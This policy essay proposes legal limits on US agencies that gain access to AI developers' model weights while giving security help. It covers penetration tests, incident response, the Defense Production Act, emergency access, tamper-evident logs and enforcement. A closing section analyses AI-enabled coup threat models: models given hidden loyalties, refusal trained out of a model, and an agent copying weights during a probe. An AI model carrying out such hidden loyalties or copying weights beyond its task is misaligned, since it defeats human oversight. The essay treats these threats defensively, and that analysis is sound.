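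Military law has no equivalent of the ban on holding keys. The Army may keep armored vehicles on a base beside any American city, and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts only what soldiers do with them. Restricting only use works for armored vehicles because people notice them in the street, but nobody outside a government data center would notice an official starting up a model there. So if an agency builds and guards a data center for a developer, the developer should keep the decryption keys. Some risk remains because a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and people who control the building may find a way to read them at that moment. Chips that keep data encrypted while processing it make this harder, but not impossible.

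A developer should not be able to waive any part of this rule in an agreement about security help. A company under attack is in a poor position to bargain, and an agency could make its help depend on a waiver. If the company wants to let the agency use the model, it can sell access in a separate contract.

### What counts as a security purpose

In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta of Ohio filed an amendment to the annual defense bill that tries to separate security work on AI from other work. The amendment, published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would let companies cooperate on AI security without breaking antitrust law. It covers sharing only between "non-Federal" bodies, so it would not govern an agency that helps a developer. But it deals with the same drafting problem, because a company that receives a rival's security information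 could use it to compete.

It is unclear whether the House voted on the amendment. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) shows that members could offer only the amendments the committee had selected. The House passed the defense bill in July, according to the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). On July 23, Latta and eight colleagues from both parties introduced a separate bill on the same subject, the U.S. Congress' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a Senate bill the same day, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing* (2026). The separate House bill suggests that the defense bill left out the amendment, but does not prove it, because members sometimes try both an amendment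 and a bill.

The amendment's definition of a security purpose includes protecting against, testing, investigating or mitigating a listed risk. The listed risks include the unauthorized copying of weights and distillation, where a hostile country would benefit or serious harm could follow. These parts of the definition would suit an agency rule well.

Other risks on the list would cause trouble if Congress copied the definition into a rule for agencies. One is that a hostile country will develop AI in a way that seriously threatens national security. An agency could use an American developer's model to sabotage a foreign AI laboratory and accurately say that it was mitigating that risk. Another is that a model will help someone build a cyber weapon, and "evaluating" that risk could involve building one. These definitions are reasonable for two companies sharing information, because companies,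 unlike some agencies, have no legitimate role in attacking foreign laboratories.

A rule for agencies needs a narrower purpose, which is to protect this developer's model and the computers that hold it from access the developer has not authorized. The agency should also have to write down the threat and the task before starting work. Courts applying the military purpose doctrine have sometimes accepted interests that were hard to check, and a written record at least stops an agency from inventing a task afterward.

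The amendment allows sharing for an "exclusive purpose", but defines this to mean that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the use is for anything else. Suppose an agency has 10,000 hours of computing on a developer's servers to test the model's security, and it uses 300 of them to look for flaws in foreign software that it wants to break into. A judge could easily call that 3 percent insubstantial.

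Three hundred hours, or twelve and a half days of continuous use, is still enough for a great deal of work. If the servers produce 1,000 words a second by answering many requests at once, the agency would get more than a billion words in that time, and describing one useful flaw might take only a few hundred.

Measuring by share would also let an agency make its private work lawful by asking for more security testing. The same 300 hours would be 30 percent of a 1,000-hour project, which a judge would find substantial, but a smaller share of a longer one. The rule would therefore reward the agencies that took the most access. The amendment does not specify whether to measure the "part" in hours, money or importance, and each measure could give a different answer.

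The phrase is sensible for companies. The main antitrust concern is that competitors will use security as a cover for fixing prices or dividing markets, and an engineer who reuses a borrowed security tool for another job does little harm of that kind. For agencies, the allowance should be zero hours. A tester could still ask the model to summarize the test results, because that request is part of the security task and a decent task description would include it. The rule can treat a question typed into the wrong window as an accident.

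Three other parts of the amendment are worth keeping. First, a company that receives help must have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. Second, a company that claims the exemption must prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively for security. By contrast, people who sue over military policing usually have to prove that soldiers did something forbidden. With AI, that would be nearly impossible, since the agency would often hold the only records. Third, companies that plan to delay a model together must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which may use the information "solely" to decide whether to seek a court order against the arrangement. An agency rule should borrow the word "solely," because this clause makes no exception for insubstantial other uses.

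### Five cases

The three tests that judges devised after Wounded Knee ask about soldiers and citizens, so they need some translation.

A court would replace the direct active use test by asking whether the agency ran, copied, altered or directed the model, or held its keys. It would replace the pervasiveness test by asking whether agency staff were so involved that the developer no longer made its own decisions about the model.

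The third test, whether soldiers actually exercised power over citizens, needs the most change. For weights, a better test would be whether the agency has gained the ability to control the model without the developer's agreement. An agency could use a hidden copy for years before anyone could prove it, so a court that waited for proof of use would usually act too late.

| Case | Barred act? | Pervades the developer's decisions? | Able to control the model? | Result |
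|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat intelligence | No | No | No | Allowed |
| Test attack that reaches the weights | No, if the testers stop there | No | Yes, until the developer replaces the stolen passwords | Allowed, with a fixed stopping point |
| Incident response that captures weights in memory | Yes, copying | Possibly, if it lasts for months | Yes, if a usable copy leaves the developer's control | Allowed under a narrow exception |
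| Pre-release capability test | Yes, running | Probably not | Not if the model stays on the developer's computers | Allowed under a test plan |
| Ordinary purchase of access | Yes, running | No | Depends on who holds the weights | Outside the rule |

Only the first test is clear enough to decide whether a particular engineer has broken the rule. The other two are suited to reviewing a whole arrangement. For example, if agency staff have worked in a developer's security office for two years and approve every change, most of them should leave, even though no single person has done anything wrong.

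Sharing threat intelligence raises no difficulty under any test. If the NSA learns that a foreign service plans to bribe an engineer at an AI company and warns the company, it is acting like the Army when it passes on what it sees during a training flight. The House seems interested in whether such sharing works. Its Rules Committee let members offer an amendment directing the Government Accountability Office to review how well the Defense Department shares cyber intelligence with private companies and local governments.

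To find the foreign service's hackers, the NSA may ask for the company's network records, which could include what customers typed into the model. The Defense Department has a rule against giving police information they could not legally obtain themselves. The assist-but-not-use rule needs a similar provision, so that an agency cannot receive, while helping a company, information it would otherwise need a warrant to get.

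A developer invites an agency team to test its security by trying to steal its model. After three weeks, the team has an administrator's password and can open the file that holds the weights. The team has shown that the model could be stolen, and it has not yet run or copied anything.

The team may want to test whether the developer would notice a large file leaving the building. To let the team do this without sending the weights, the developer can place a file of random numbers, equal in size, beside them. Random numbers cross a network exactly as weights do, so sending that file tests the alarms without taking anything of value. The team must also report every password it has stolen, and the developer should replace them the same day, because the team can use them until then.

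A team that wants to see how far it can get may go beyond its task, as the Marines near Redford did when they stopped watching a riverbank and followed Esequiel Hernández. The written task should specify where the attack ends, and the developer should be able to stop it sooner.

A literal ban would do real damage during an incident response. Suppose intruders are inside a developer's network and the developer asks the FBI or the NSA for help. Some hostile programs exist only in a computer's working memory and disappear when it restarts, so responders often save a snapshot of the memory before they do anything else. If the machine is running or loading a model, the snapshot may contain some of the weights. Large models usually run across several machines, so one snapshot may hold only a fragment, but a full set could hold the whole model.

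The responders have then copied weights, which the rule forbids, even though they had good reasons. The rule needs an exception for unavoidable copies. The exception should apply only if the snapshot stays on the developer's equipment, under the developer's keys, while the responders extract the hostile program. They can take that program with them, but they should delete the rest of the snapshot by a fixed date, with the developer watching. If prosecutors need the full snapshot as evidence, the developer can keep it for them.

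Military law would be a bad model on this point. If the allowance in § 271 for information the forces happen to collect applied to weights, an agency that came across a frontier model while looking for something else could keep it or pass it on.

An agency that pays for a model and uses it to translate documents has run it on purpose, for its own ends. The rule should not apply here, because the agency did not get access through protective work. The Posse Comitatus Act likewise does not keep the Army from fighting a war.

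The rule still matters if the NSA can buy the model it is forbidden to borrow, mainly because a seller can refuse, set a price and attach conditions. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, OpenAI's agreement with the government ruled out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated social credit decisions. A model taken during a security visit would come with no such conditions. Developers also have more reason to let government experts in if the government cannot use the visit to take the model without paying.

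But the rule would do nothing about the uses of AI that worry many people most. Just Security warns that the Pentagon's deals to run commercial models on classified networks give the administration a powerful new means of surveillance that it could turn on Americans. The rule wouldn't cover those deals because they are purchases. O'Keefe's proposal might cover them, because whether it applies depends on the task, and a Congress worried about surveillance should start with that proposal.

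An agency might copy a model during an emergency and later buy a license to make the copy look legitimate. A purchase should therefore cover only the copy or account that the developer delivers under the contract, and should never legalize one the agency already had.

### Testing a model means running it

The comparison with military law first fails seriously with pre-release capability tests, because helping an agency test a model can be the same act as using it. In policing, an observer could tell the two apart, since a soldier can teach a deputy to operate a radar without arresting anyone. But a tester cannot find out whether a model can break into a hospital's network without having the model try, and the tester may type the same words as someone using the model for a real break-in.

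The government already works with AI companies on these tests. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department's testing center examine their models before release. Banning all such tests would be absurd, but exempting anything called a test would be almost as bad, because an agency could translate a million intercepted messages and call it a test.

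O'Keefe faces the same difficulty. He would let agencies develop and test AI for sensitive tasks without asking Congress first, since they could not otherwise show Congress what they want to deploy. He accepts that "testing and development" must be defined carefully to prevent evasion, but considers this "a manageable legislative drafting task". That is probably too optimistic for weights. Under his plan, an agency that wants to keep using a system must eventually get Congress to vote on it, which gives the agency a reason not to abuse the testing exemption. But a security agency with thirty days of early access may get everything it wants from the test itself.

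A more practical way to draw the line would be to require that tests use tasks with known answers or invented targets. An agency could give the model messages that its own linguists have already translated, which would show how well the model translates without telling the agency anything new about the people who wrote them. It could also measure how well the model attacks a network that its engineers built for the purpose, without gaining entry to anyone's real network. An inspector could check a sample of the tasks afterward without having to guess at anyone's motives.

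This would not cover everything worth testing. The most important question about a model that can hack is whether it finds flaws that no human has found, and nobody can prepare the answers to that in advance. When a test turns up an unknown flaw in real software, the finding is both a test result and a weapon. The test plan should require the agency to tell the software's maker and forbid it to use the flaw in the meantime. The NSA would dislike this, with some reason, because it would sometimes have to give up a flaw that its own staff might have found a month later, but it would lose nothing that it had before the developer lent it the model.

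Somebody also has to keep a record of what the testers ask. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research group that studies how AI might concentrate power, calls for comprehensive logs of the government's use of AI and for treating them as federal records. It notes that government contracts often require the company to retain no data. The simplest check on a test would be a log that the developer could read, but classified questions may reveal what an agency knows about a foreign network or how it broke in. An official outside the testing agency would have to hold the log of those questions. That is a weaker check than review by the developer, because the official may not recognize a suspicious question.

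Requiring tests to have known answers, invented targets and a log would catch an agency that used a test as cover for a large project, but would probably miss a tester who slipped three real questions in among ten thousand. Because a soldier could not hide an arrest so easily, the rule will always be weaker here than the Posse Comitatus Act.

### A copy outlasts the access

The second failure concerns what happens after the assistance ends. If a developer cancels an agency's password, the agency still has any copies of the weights it has already made. By contrast, soldiers stop policing a street when they leave it, and when the Pentagon recalls armored vehicles from a police department, it can count the ones that come back.

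Copying a model's weights can take only minutes. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes the weights as amounting to a single computer file. One trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up eight trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link carries ten billion bits a second, so it could transfer the file in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. Operators often compress weights to half a byte each, which would cut the time to under seven minutes.

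Most remedies in military law are based on the assumption that stopping the conduct stops the harm. A judge who finds soldiers running a roadblock can order them to take it down, and anyone can see whether they did. A judge could also order an agency to delete a model, but inspecting the agency's computers could not prove that no other copy existed elsewhere, so the developer would have to rely on a sworn statement from the same agency that took the weights.

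A copy of a model's weights loses value as developers release better models every few months. This reduces the risk somewhat when an agency wants the strongest possible hacking model, because its rivals would have better tools than a year-old copy. It reduces the risk much less when the agency wants to read large numbers of ordinary messages, because a model that does that well today will still do it well in five years. An agency that helps protect each new model could also copy each one.

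So the rule has to rely mostly on safeguards set up before anyone touches the weights, and many of these are technical. For instance, the developer can limit the link out of the secure room to 10 megabits a second, a thousandth of the speed in the example, so that copying the weights takes more than nine days instead of 13 minutes. That leaves time for an alarm to sound and for someone to unplug a cable. The limit hardly hinders a test, because written answers are tiny compared with the model.

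A slow network link does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. To prevent that, the developer needs routine precautions such as searching bags, sealing ports and requiring two people to be present when anyone opens the storage. These should apply to agency staff too, including those who designed them.

The legal ban still matters for copies that these measures fail to prevent, and it should continue after the assignment ends. The Posse Comitatus Act never needed a clause about what soldiers may do with an arrest after their assignment ends, but a rule for weights needs to specify that the ban lasts as long as the copy exists and binds everyone who later opens the file.

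## Emergency powers and enforcement in a rule for AI

An official will eventually claim that keeping the ban on agencies using the AI systems they protect would endanger the country. The Posse Comitatus Act has an exception for the Insurrection Act, whose loose terms leave the decision to deploy troops almost entirely to the president. Congress could give a rule for AI model weights the same kind of exception, a narrower one, or none.

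### An attack that only the model can counter

Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals a frontier model and uses it to break into the control systems of American power companies through previously unknown flaws. The developer's own copy could find the same flaws in hours. An NSA team is already in the developer's offices helping to investigate the theft, but the rule bars it from querying the model. Few people would defend that restriction if the power were failing.

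The example supports an exception only if the developer cannot or will not help. Otherwise its staff could offer their findings to the power companies, or the NSA could buy access under a contract agreed in advance. An exception would matter if the developer demanded unacceptable terms, if the attack had disabled its offices, or if its own executives were working with the attackers.

There are good reasons to refuse agencies the use of the AI systems they protect, even in an emergency. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) expect less scrutiny in a crisis, when a head of state might use emergency powers to deploy AI quickly. A copy of the weights made for the crisis would also still exist after it ended.

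These are strong reasons against letting an agency copy a model in an emergency, but weaker ones against letting it run the model on the developer's computers. The exception should therefore lift only the ban on running the model and keep the bans on copying, altering, directing and holding keys. The developer would record every question the agency asked and could close the agency's account afterward.

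The developer could store an encrypted copy of the model at a second site in case its own computers go down. It could split the key into three parts, any two of which would open the copy, then keep one part and give the others to a court and an independent custodian. The court and the custodian could then open the copy without the developer, but the agency could never open it alone. A second copy gives thieves another target, so this makes sense only for models that the country depends on heavily.

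### Who declares the emergency, and for how long

The president should have to declare the emergency personally, rather than the head of the agency that wants the model, who has the most to gain from it. An amendment before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June took a similar approach to the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. It would stop the president from controlling the civilian supply of a material for more than a year unless he personally reported to Congress that national defense required up to 180 more days.

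A president who signs an emergency declaration cannot easily blame a subordinate for it, but his signature does not prove that the emergency is real. He should have to show that an attack is under way or about to begin, that the developer cannot or will not do the work, and that no other model would serve. The last condition would often be hard to meet, because officials would have to explain why every other model they could use was inadequate. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems.

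A judge can check an agency's claim of an emergency without delaying the response. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general can approve emergency wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days. That court can read classified evidence. It normally hears only the government's side, which is a serious weakness. In a dispute over model weights, though, the developer's lawyers could argue the other side if they had security clearances.

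A seven-day limit on emergency use would be too long for a model. At 1,000 words a second, an agency could get about 600 million words from it in a week, compared with 86 million in a day. A 24-hour limit would still let the NSA start work on the power companies' problem immediately.

Emergency access to a model should end automatically after a month unless Congress extends it, rather than last until Congress ends it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overrule the executive by a vote of one chamber; it has to pass a bill, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the national emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the measure and the emergency continued. If emergency access lasted until Congress ended it, a president could keep it going with the support of only a little over a third of one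 chamber.

The table sets this exception beside three rules for sending troops.

| Design | Who declares | What they must show | Time limit | Outside approval | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurrection Act | President | Broad conditions that the president mostly judges himself | None | A state's request, under § 251 only | Very deferential |
| Law of 1792, on obstruction of federal law | President | Opposition too strong for courts and marshals | Until 30 days after the start of Congress's next session | A judge's notice beforehand | Through that notice |
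| Brennan Center plan | President | More clearly defined conditions | Seven days without a vote | Congress, after seven days | Yes |
| Exception for weights | President, personally | An attack, no other suitable model, and a developer that cannot or will not help | 24 hours, then up to 30 days | A judge after 24 hours; a new law after 30 days | Yes, with the developer heard |

### The Defense Production Act

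A careful exception would achieve little if the president could get the model under another law. The most likely one is the Defense Production Act of 1950. On February 24, 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract limits, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against the company, which some experts told AP would be unprecedented. Hegseth used the supply chain label instead (Endrias and Rozenshtein 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*). No court appears to have decided whether the Act applies to AI models.

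Title I of the Defense Production Act, the law's main power of compulsion, lets the president move government orders ahead of a company's other work, require companies to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argues that whether the government can use the Act to compel Anthropic depends on what it demands.

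The easiest demand for the government to make would be priority over other customers. If a developer sells access to its model, officials could require the developer to answer their requests first. Rozenshtein considers this power well established because agencies regularly use it for defense purchases, including software.

A demand for the same model without the company's contract limits is harder to judge. The government could argue that it is changing only the terms of sale, not the product. Regulations let a company reject an order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. The government could also rely on its power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of what it sells, and that it doesn't offer anyone an unrestricted Claude. Rozenshtein thinks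 the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government. But presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War, and courts have grown skeptical of claims to vast authority based on vague statutes.

A government demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its restrictions would be much more like a demand for a new product. The law's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, so officials could argue that it covers retraining. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, answers that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily supply. When the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, a magistrate judge in New York refused, but the FBI was relying on a much weaker law. Forced retraining would also raise the unsettled question of whether a developer's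 training choices are protected speech.

None of these demands is quite a demand for the weights themselves. Ball and Frazier discuss the closest case, compulsory testing, and conclude that no part of the law neatly covers forcing a company to disclose a model to the government. President Biden used Title VII, which lets officials collect information from industry, to require reports on AI models. In January 2024 his administration was preparing to make developers report their safety tests, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). Trump canceled the underlying order in 2025. Requiring developers to report test results is a much narrower power than taking their models.

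The law also suits model weights poorly because Congress wrote it to deal with shortages. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I requires the president to find that a material is scarce and that the military cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Aluminum that goes to the Air Force is unavailable to a car factory, but copying a model takes nothing from its other users. The chips that run the model are scarce, which is another reason to think the law suits priority access better than a transfer of weights. The government could answer that it needs those findings only to control a whole market, not to order one copy.

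A developer that sells access only through its own computers could probably resist an order for its weights, because it does not supply them to anyone. A developer that has already installed its model in government data centers would have a weaker case. Neither would have much time to challenge the order. Refusing an order can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court to intervene, which can take days, while an agency could copy the weights in minutes. Any law that lets the government demand weights should keep them where they are until a judge has ruled.

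Officials may also get what they want without issuing an order. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays a Washington Post report that in November 2026 Pentagon leaders discussed using the Act as leverage to make the chipmaker Nvidia bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive. Nothing in the Act clearly lets a president choose a company's chief executive. But one of the three unnamed sources said the government could have forced Nvidia to shift production to military projects, which could have hurt its profits. A Pentagon official said the conversations never happened, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said it did not regard the discussions as a threat. The report is therefore uncertain evidence of what happened with Nvidia, but an AI developer's lawyers would still have to plan for the same kind of pressure.

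### Closing the other routes

Congress could close much of this gap by copying the word "expressly" from the Posse Comitatus Act. An agency could then use weights it had accessed through security work only if a statute specifically mentioned model weights, which the Defense Production Act does not do. Since government lawyers have found ways around that word before, the rule should also name the Defense Production Act. The rule could preserve the power to demand priority service while excluding orders to retrain a model or hand over its weights or keys.

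A pending House bill, H.R. 7688, would let the president use Title I only during a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate companion by mid-August, the Congressional Research Service reports. The limit would do little to protect AI systems, because a president can declare a national emergency on his own judgment, as Trump did at the border in 2025.

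Congress has regular chances to add a better limit because most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes an extension from January 30 to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains the next extension, to December 11, which changed only the expiration date. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the funding measure containing that extension became law in early September. The annual defense bill offers more room for a new limit, and the Senate had not yet passed that bill in late October, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

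Support could come from both Democrats and libertarians. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, objected to Hegseth's threat. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Warren saying that Congress did not pass the law to help officials "extort American companies". Grabow (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, complains in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have turned the law into a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy.

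The government could also use other powers to pressure a developer, even if those powers gave it no right to the developer's model. Harris and Cho report that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on June 12, 2026, and lifted them on June 30. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, vowed to use export controls and other tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that no specific statute limits such sanctions and that officials can impose them with little justification.

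A company that stands to lose its foreign customers may give in to pressure to waive its legal protection and hand over its weights. Making such a waiver void helps only if the company is willing to challenge it. Congress could add some protection by requiring officials to report any request for unpublished weights to its intelligence committees, whether or not the company agreed. Officials could still make threats in private, but the resulting transfer would be harder to explain.

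### Finding out that someone ran the model

California could prove its case about Los Angeles partly because people had filmed the soldiers. Someone who runs a model in a government data center may leave only a log, which the agency may control. Any discussion of enforcement therefore has to address detection before punishment.

If the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can record every request. An agency that has a working copy should keep a log that it cannot secretly change. Each entry can include a short code computed from the previous entry, so that changing an old entry makes all the later codes wrong. The agency would send the newest code to an outside auditor every hour. The auditor could later check that the log was intact, without having seen officials' questions as they were asked.

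An intact log can still be incomplete, so the auditor should compare it with the computers' activity. Suppose an agency has 1,000 chips for testing a model, which gives it 24,000 chip-hours a day. If the logged requests account for 18,000 of those hours and the chips were idle for 4,000, somebody needs to explain the other 2,000. This comparison would expose a large hidden project, but it would miss a few extra questions or a copy of the model running on machines the auditor does not know about.

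The auditor would probably need a tip from someone inside to find that copy. Forethought proposes letting national security whistleblowers speak to Congress and strengthening the Government Accountability Office to audit secret uses of AI. It also proposes software that would automatically flag suspicious AI activity to courts or congressional committees. Automatic flags suit this rule well because a request to open the weights outside working hours is easy to recognize, while a model's answer to a classified question is much harder for an outsider to judge.

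The auditor's job should not depend on the agency being audited. Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, have access and expertise, but Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office answers to Congress, so it is more independent of the president, but it would need a clear legal right to enter intelligence agencies' data centers. Using both would cost more, but a president could not end the audits by firing one official.

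Officials should report each emergency use, each unavoidable copy and each missed deletion date to Congress within 48 hours, so that the auditor's findings reach a body that can act on them. Congress cannot rely on the executive to volunteer such information. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted on October 13, 2026, that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models, leaving it unclear which models the framework covered. Notice alone punishes nobody, but the committees can hold hearings and cut an agency's budget.

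### Penalties, lawsuits and contracts

Criminal penalties would depend on the Justice Department, as they do under the Posse Comitatus Act, which has no confirmed convictions. A rule for weights could improve on the Act by having every helper sign a written assignment that forbids copying, which would make it easier for prosecutors to prove that a violation was deliberate. Congress could also make keeping an illegal copy a continuing offense, so that the usual five-year limit on prosecution would not start while the copy was hidden.

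The heaviest penalties should fall on the official who authorizes a forbidden use. An official who asks for a secret legal opinion and then relies on it has more choice than a junior engineer whose agency's lawyers have told him that a copy is legal. The engineer is in much the same position as the private at the drug raid.

A lawsuit by the developer could be more useful than prosecution because it does not depend on the Justice Department. The Posse Comitatus Act gives nobody a right to sue, but this rule should give the developer one. Developers could rarely prove how much a secret copy had cost them, so Congress should set minimum damages. It has already done this in a law that lets people sue the government for certain willful violations of surveillance rules and recover at least $10,000 each. The minimum for a frontier model would have to be far higher to matter to an agency. A judge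 should also be able to order the agency to delete the copy and require named officials to swear that they have done so.

The government could try to stop such a suit by invoking the state secrets privilege. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act's procedure for reviewing secret evidence does not displace the privilege. Congress would have to state plainly that a judge may examine the logs in private and use them to decide the case.

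Even then, many developers would hesitate to sue a large customer that can also regulate them. Anthropic did sue over its exclusion from government work, winning in one court and losing in another. Suits would probably work best as a last resort for a company that had already fallen out with the government.

Enforcement through contracts can be faster because a contract can let a company cut off service. A 2026 framework for AI companies' government contracts relies heavily on this power. It would allow the most sensitive uses, such as choosing military targets or analyzing individuals, only on systems where the company can monitor use and suspend service within 72 hours. Companies would supply disconnected systems with models for narrow jobs such as translation, under licenses that expire after a year. If a customer obstructed monitoring, the company would suspend service within 15 days.

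The same framework would set up a seven-member review body inside the company. It could find that a contract broke the company's standards, but it generally could not block the deal. A yearly report to the company's AI staff would give the number of times leaders went ahead anyway. The power to suspend service is a stronger safeguard because, unlike the report, it doesn't depend on employees caring enough to object and leaders caring about their objections.

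For security assistance, the most useful idea to borrow is access that the developer can monitor and end. An agency team should use accounts on the developer's systems that expire when the task is done. But the rule cannot rely on contracts alone. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues found it reassuring that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. Ten months later, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with a law that might let him do that. A company can also give up its contract limits to win business.

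### When software replaces the people who refuse

The Posse Comitatus Act has worked mostly because people restrain themselves and each other, as when a lawyer narrows a request or a general objects to a plan. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this check. Even a dictator now needs soldiers to use force and officials to run the government, and they can refuse, delay or talk to reporters. If AI systems did their work, a leader could make those systems loyal to himself and would no longer need to persuade anyone.

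*AI-Enabled Coups* adds two dangers. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that testers fail to find, and a few people could get sole access to the most capable models. Together, these would let a small group plan, hack and build weapons with little human help. The argument depends on AI that outperforms top human experts, well beyond what existed when the paper appeared. The paper's first two dangers also require governments and armies to rely on such systems.

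Davidson and colleagues also estimate how much labor AI might supply. They expect the largest AI company to have enough computing power for about 10²³ operations per second by 2030, and they cite estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as a brain, that company could run the equivalent of one million to ten billion human workers. That range is far too wide for a forecast, but even its low end is many times the staff of any intelligence agency.

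The argument about refusal also holds for smaller numbers. Forethought points to South Korea in 2024, where some commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. If software had been carrying out those orders, the outcome would have depended on its training. Human refusal is also unreliable, as the troops at MacArthur Park showed, and an AI system that consistently refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened soldier. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a developer's security.

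But an official who holds the weights can train that refusal out. The ban on altering a model therefore becomes more important as agencies automate, because it protects whatever resistance the developer has built in. A rule for weights also cannot rely on an agency's staff to object. The most important safeguards are those that work even when no one in the agency objects, such as keys the agency does not hold and logs it cannot rewrite.

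The rule should cover software as well as staff. If an agency sends an AI agent to probe a developer's network and the agent copies the weights, the rule should treat the agency as having copied them. Since no one can imprison an AI system, the official who set its task should be held responsible for failing to limit it. At least two people from different organizations should have to approve before anyone opens the weights, and they should not be allowed to delegate that approval to software.

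This argument also leads to the objection that the rule as a whole leaves the developers' own leaders unchecked. Davidson and colleagues consider executives at a leading AI company the people most likely to benefit from secret loyalties, because they control how the company builds its models. A chief executive could have AI systems insert a loyalty into the next generation of models without involving a human engineer. A rule that gives the developer nearly all the keys and keeps government experts at a distance could make this easier.

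The objection is right about the danger, and the rule does not remove it. The Posse Comitatus Act likewise does not restrain a corrupt sheriff, so other laws have to. But the rule should at least not protect executives. Government security staff who see a chief executive evade the company's controls should be free to report it to the FBI, and the limits on opening the weights should apply to executives too. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends security that can withstand a company's own senior leaders, and audits that look for secret loyalties. Congress should require both in a separate law, because they would be necessary even if no agency ever helped a developer.

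An outside inspector who can examine a model but cannot take it away is a better check on executives than letting the government hold the weights. Government custody would give a second group of leaders the same opportunity, and Davidson and colleagues regard heads of state and military officials as dangerous too.

### An open route for government use

Defenders of wide executive power would object that the rule denies the government tools it needs, and that an army facing an enemy with advanced AI cannot depend on a private company's willingness to sell. Forethought accepts a version of this concern, since protecting a democracy is of little use if it loses to foreign rivals, and it prefers safeguards that only slightly reduce the government's capabilities.

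The rule would do little to hinder the government in most cases, because an agency could still buy a model from a willing seller. If several companies want the agency's business, one company's refusal is an inconvenience. If a company is too busy, the government can use its power to demand priority service and go first without receiving the model's weights.

A difficult case arises when the military needs a model that it cannot get from anyone on acceptable terms. Congress could create a separate procedure for this case that requires the government to argue publicly for taking the model. The president would ask Congress for a law naming the agency, the model, the permitted tasks, the number of copies and an end date. The company would receive fair payment and could challenge the terms in court. Details that would help an enemy could go in a classified annex, but the public would know that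 the government had taken a model and which agency had it.

Congress is slow, and a company might use the delay to raise its price. But priority service and the emergency exception would cover the first weeks, and most needs that last longer can wait for a vote. A government that expects to need its own frontier model also has time to pay someone to build one.

Any law that authorizes such use should also give access to people outside the executive. Davidson and colleagues warn against letting a few officials have sole use of the best AI, and recommend sharing it with the legislature and oversight bodies. If the Pentagon gets a model that can search millions of records, the congressional staff who investigate the Pentagon should have one that can search its logs.
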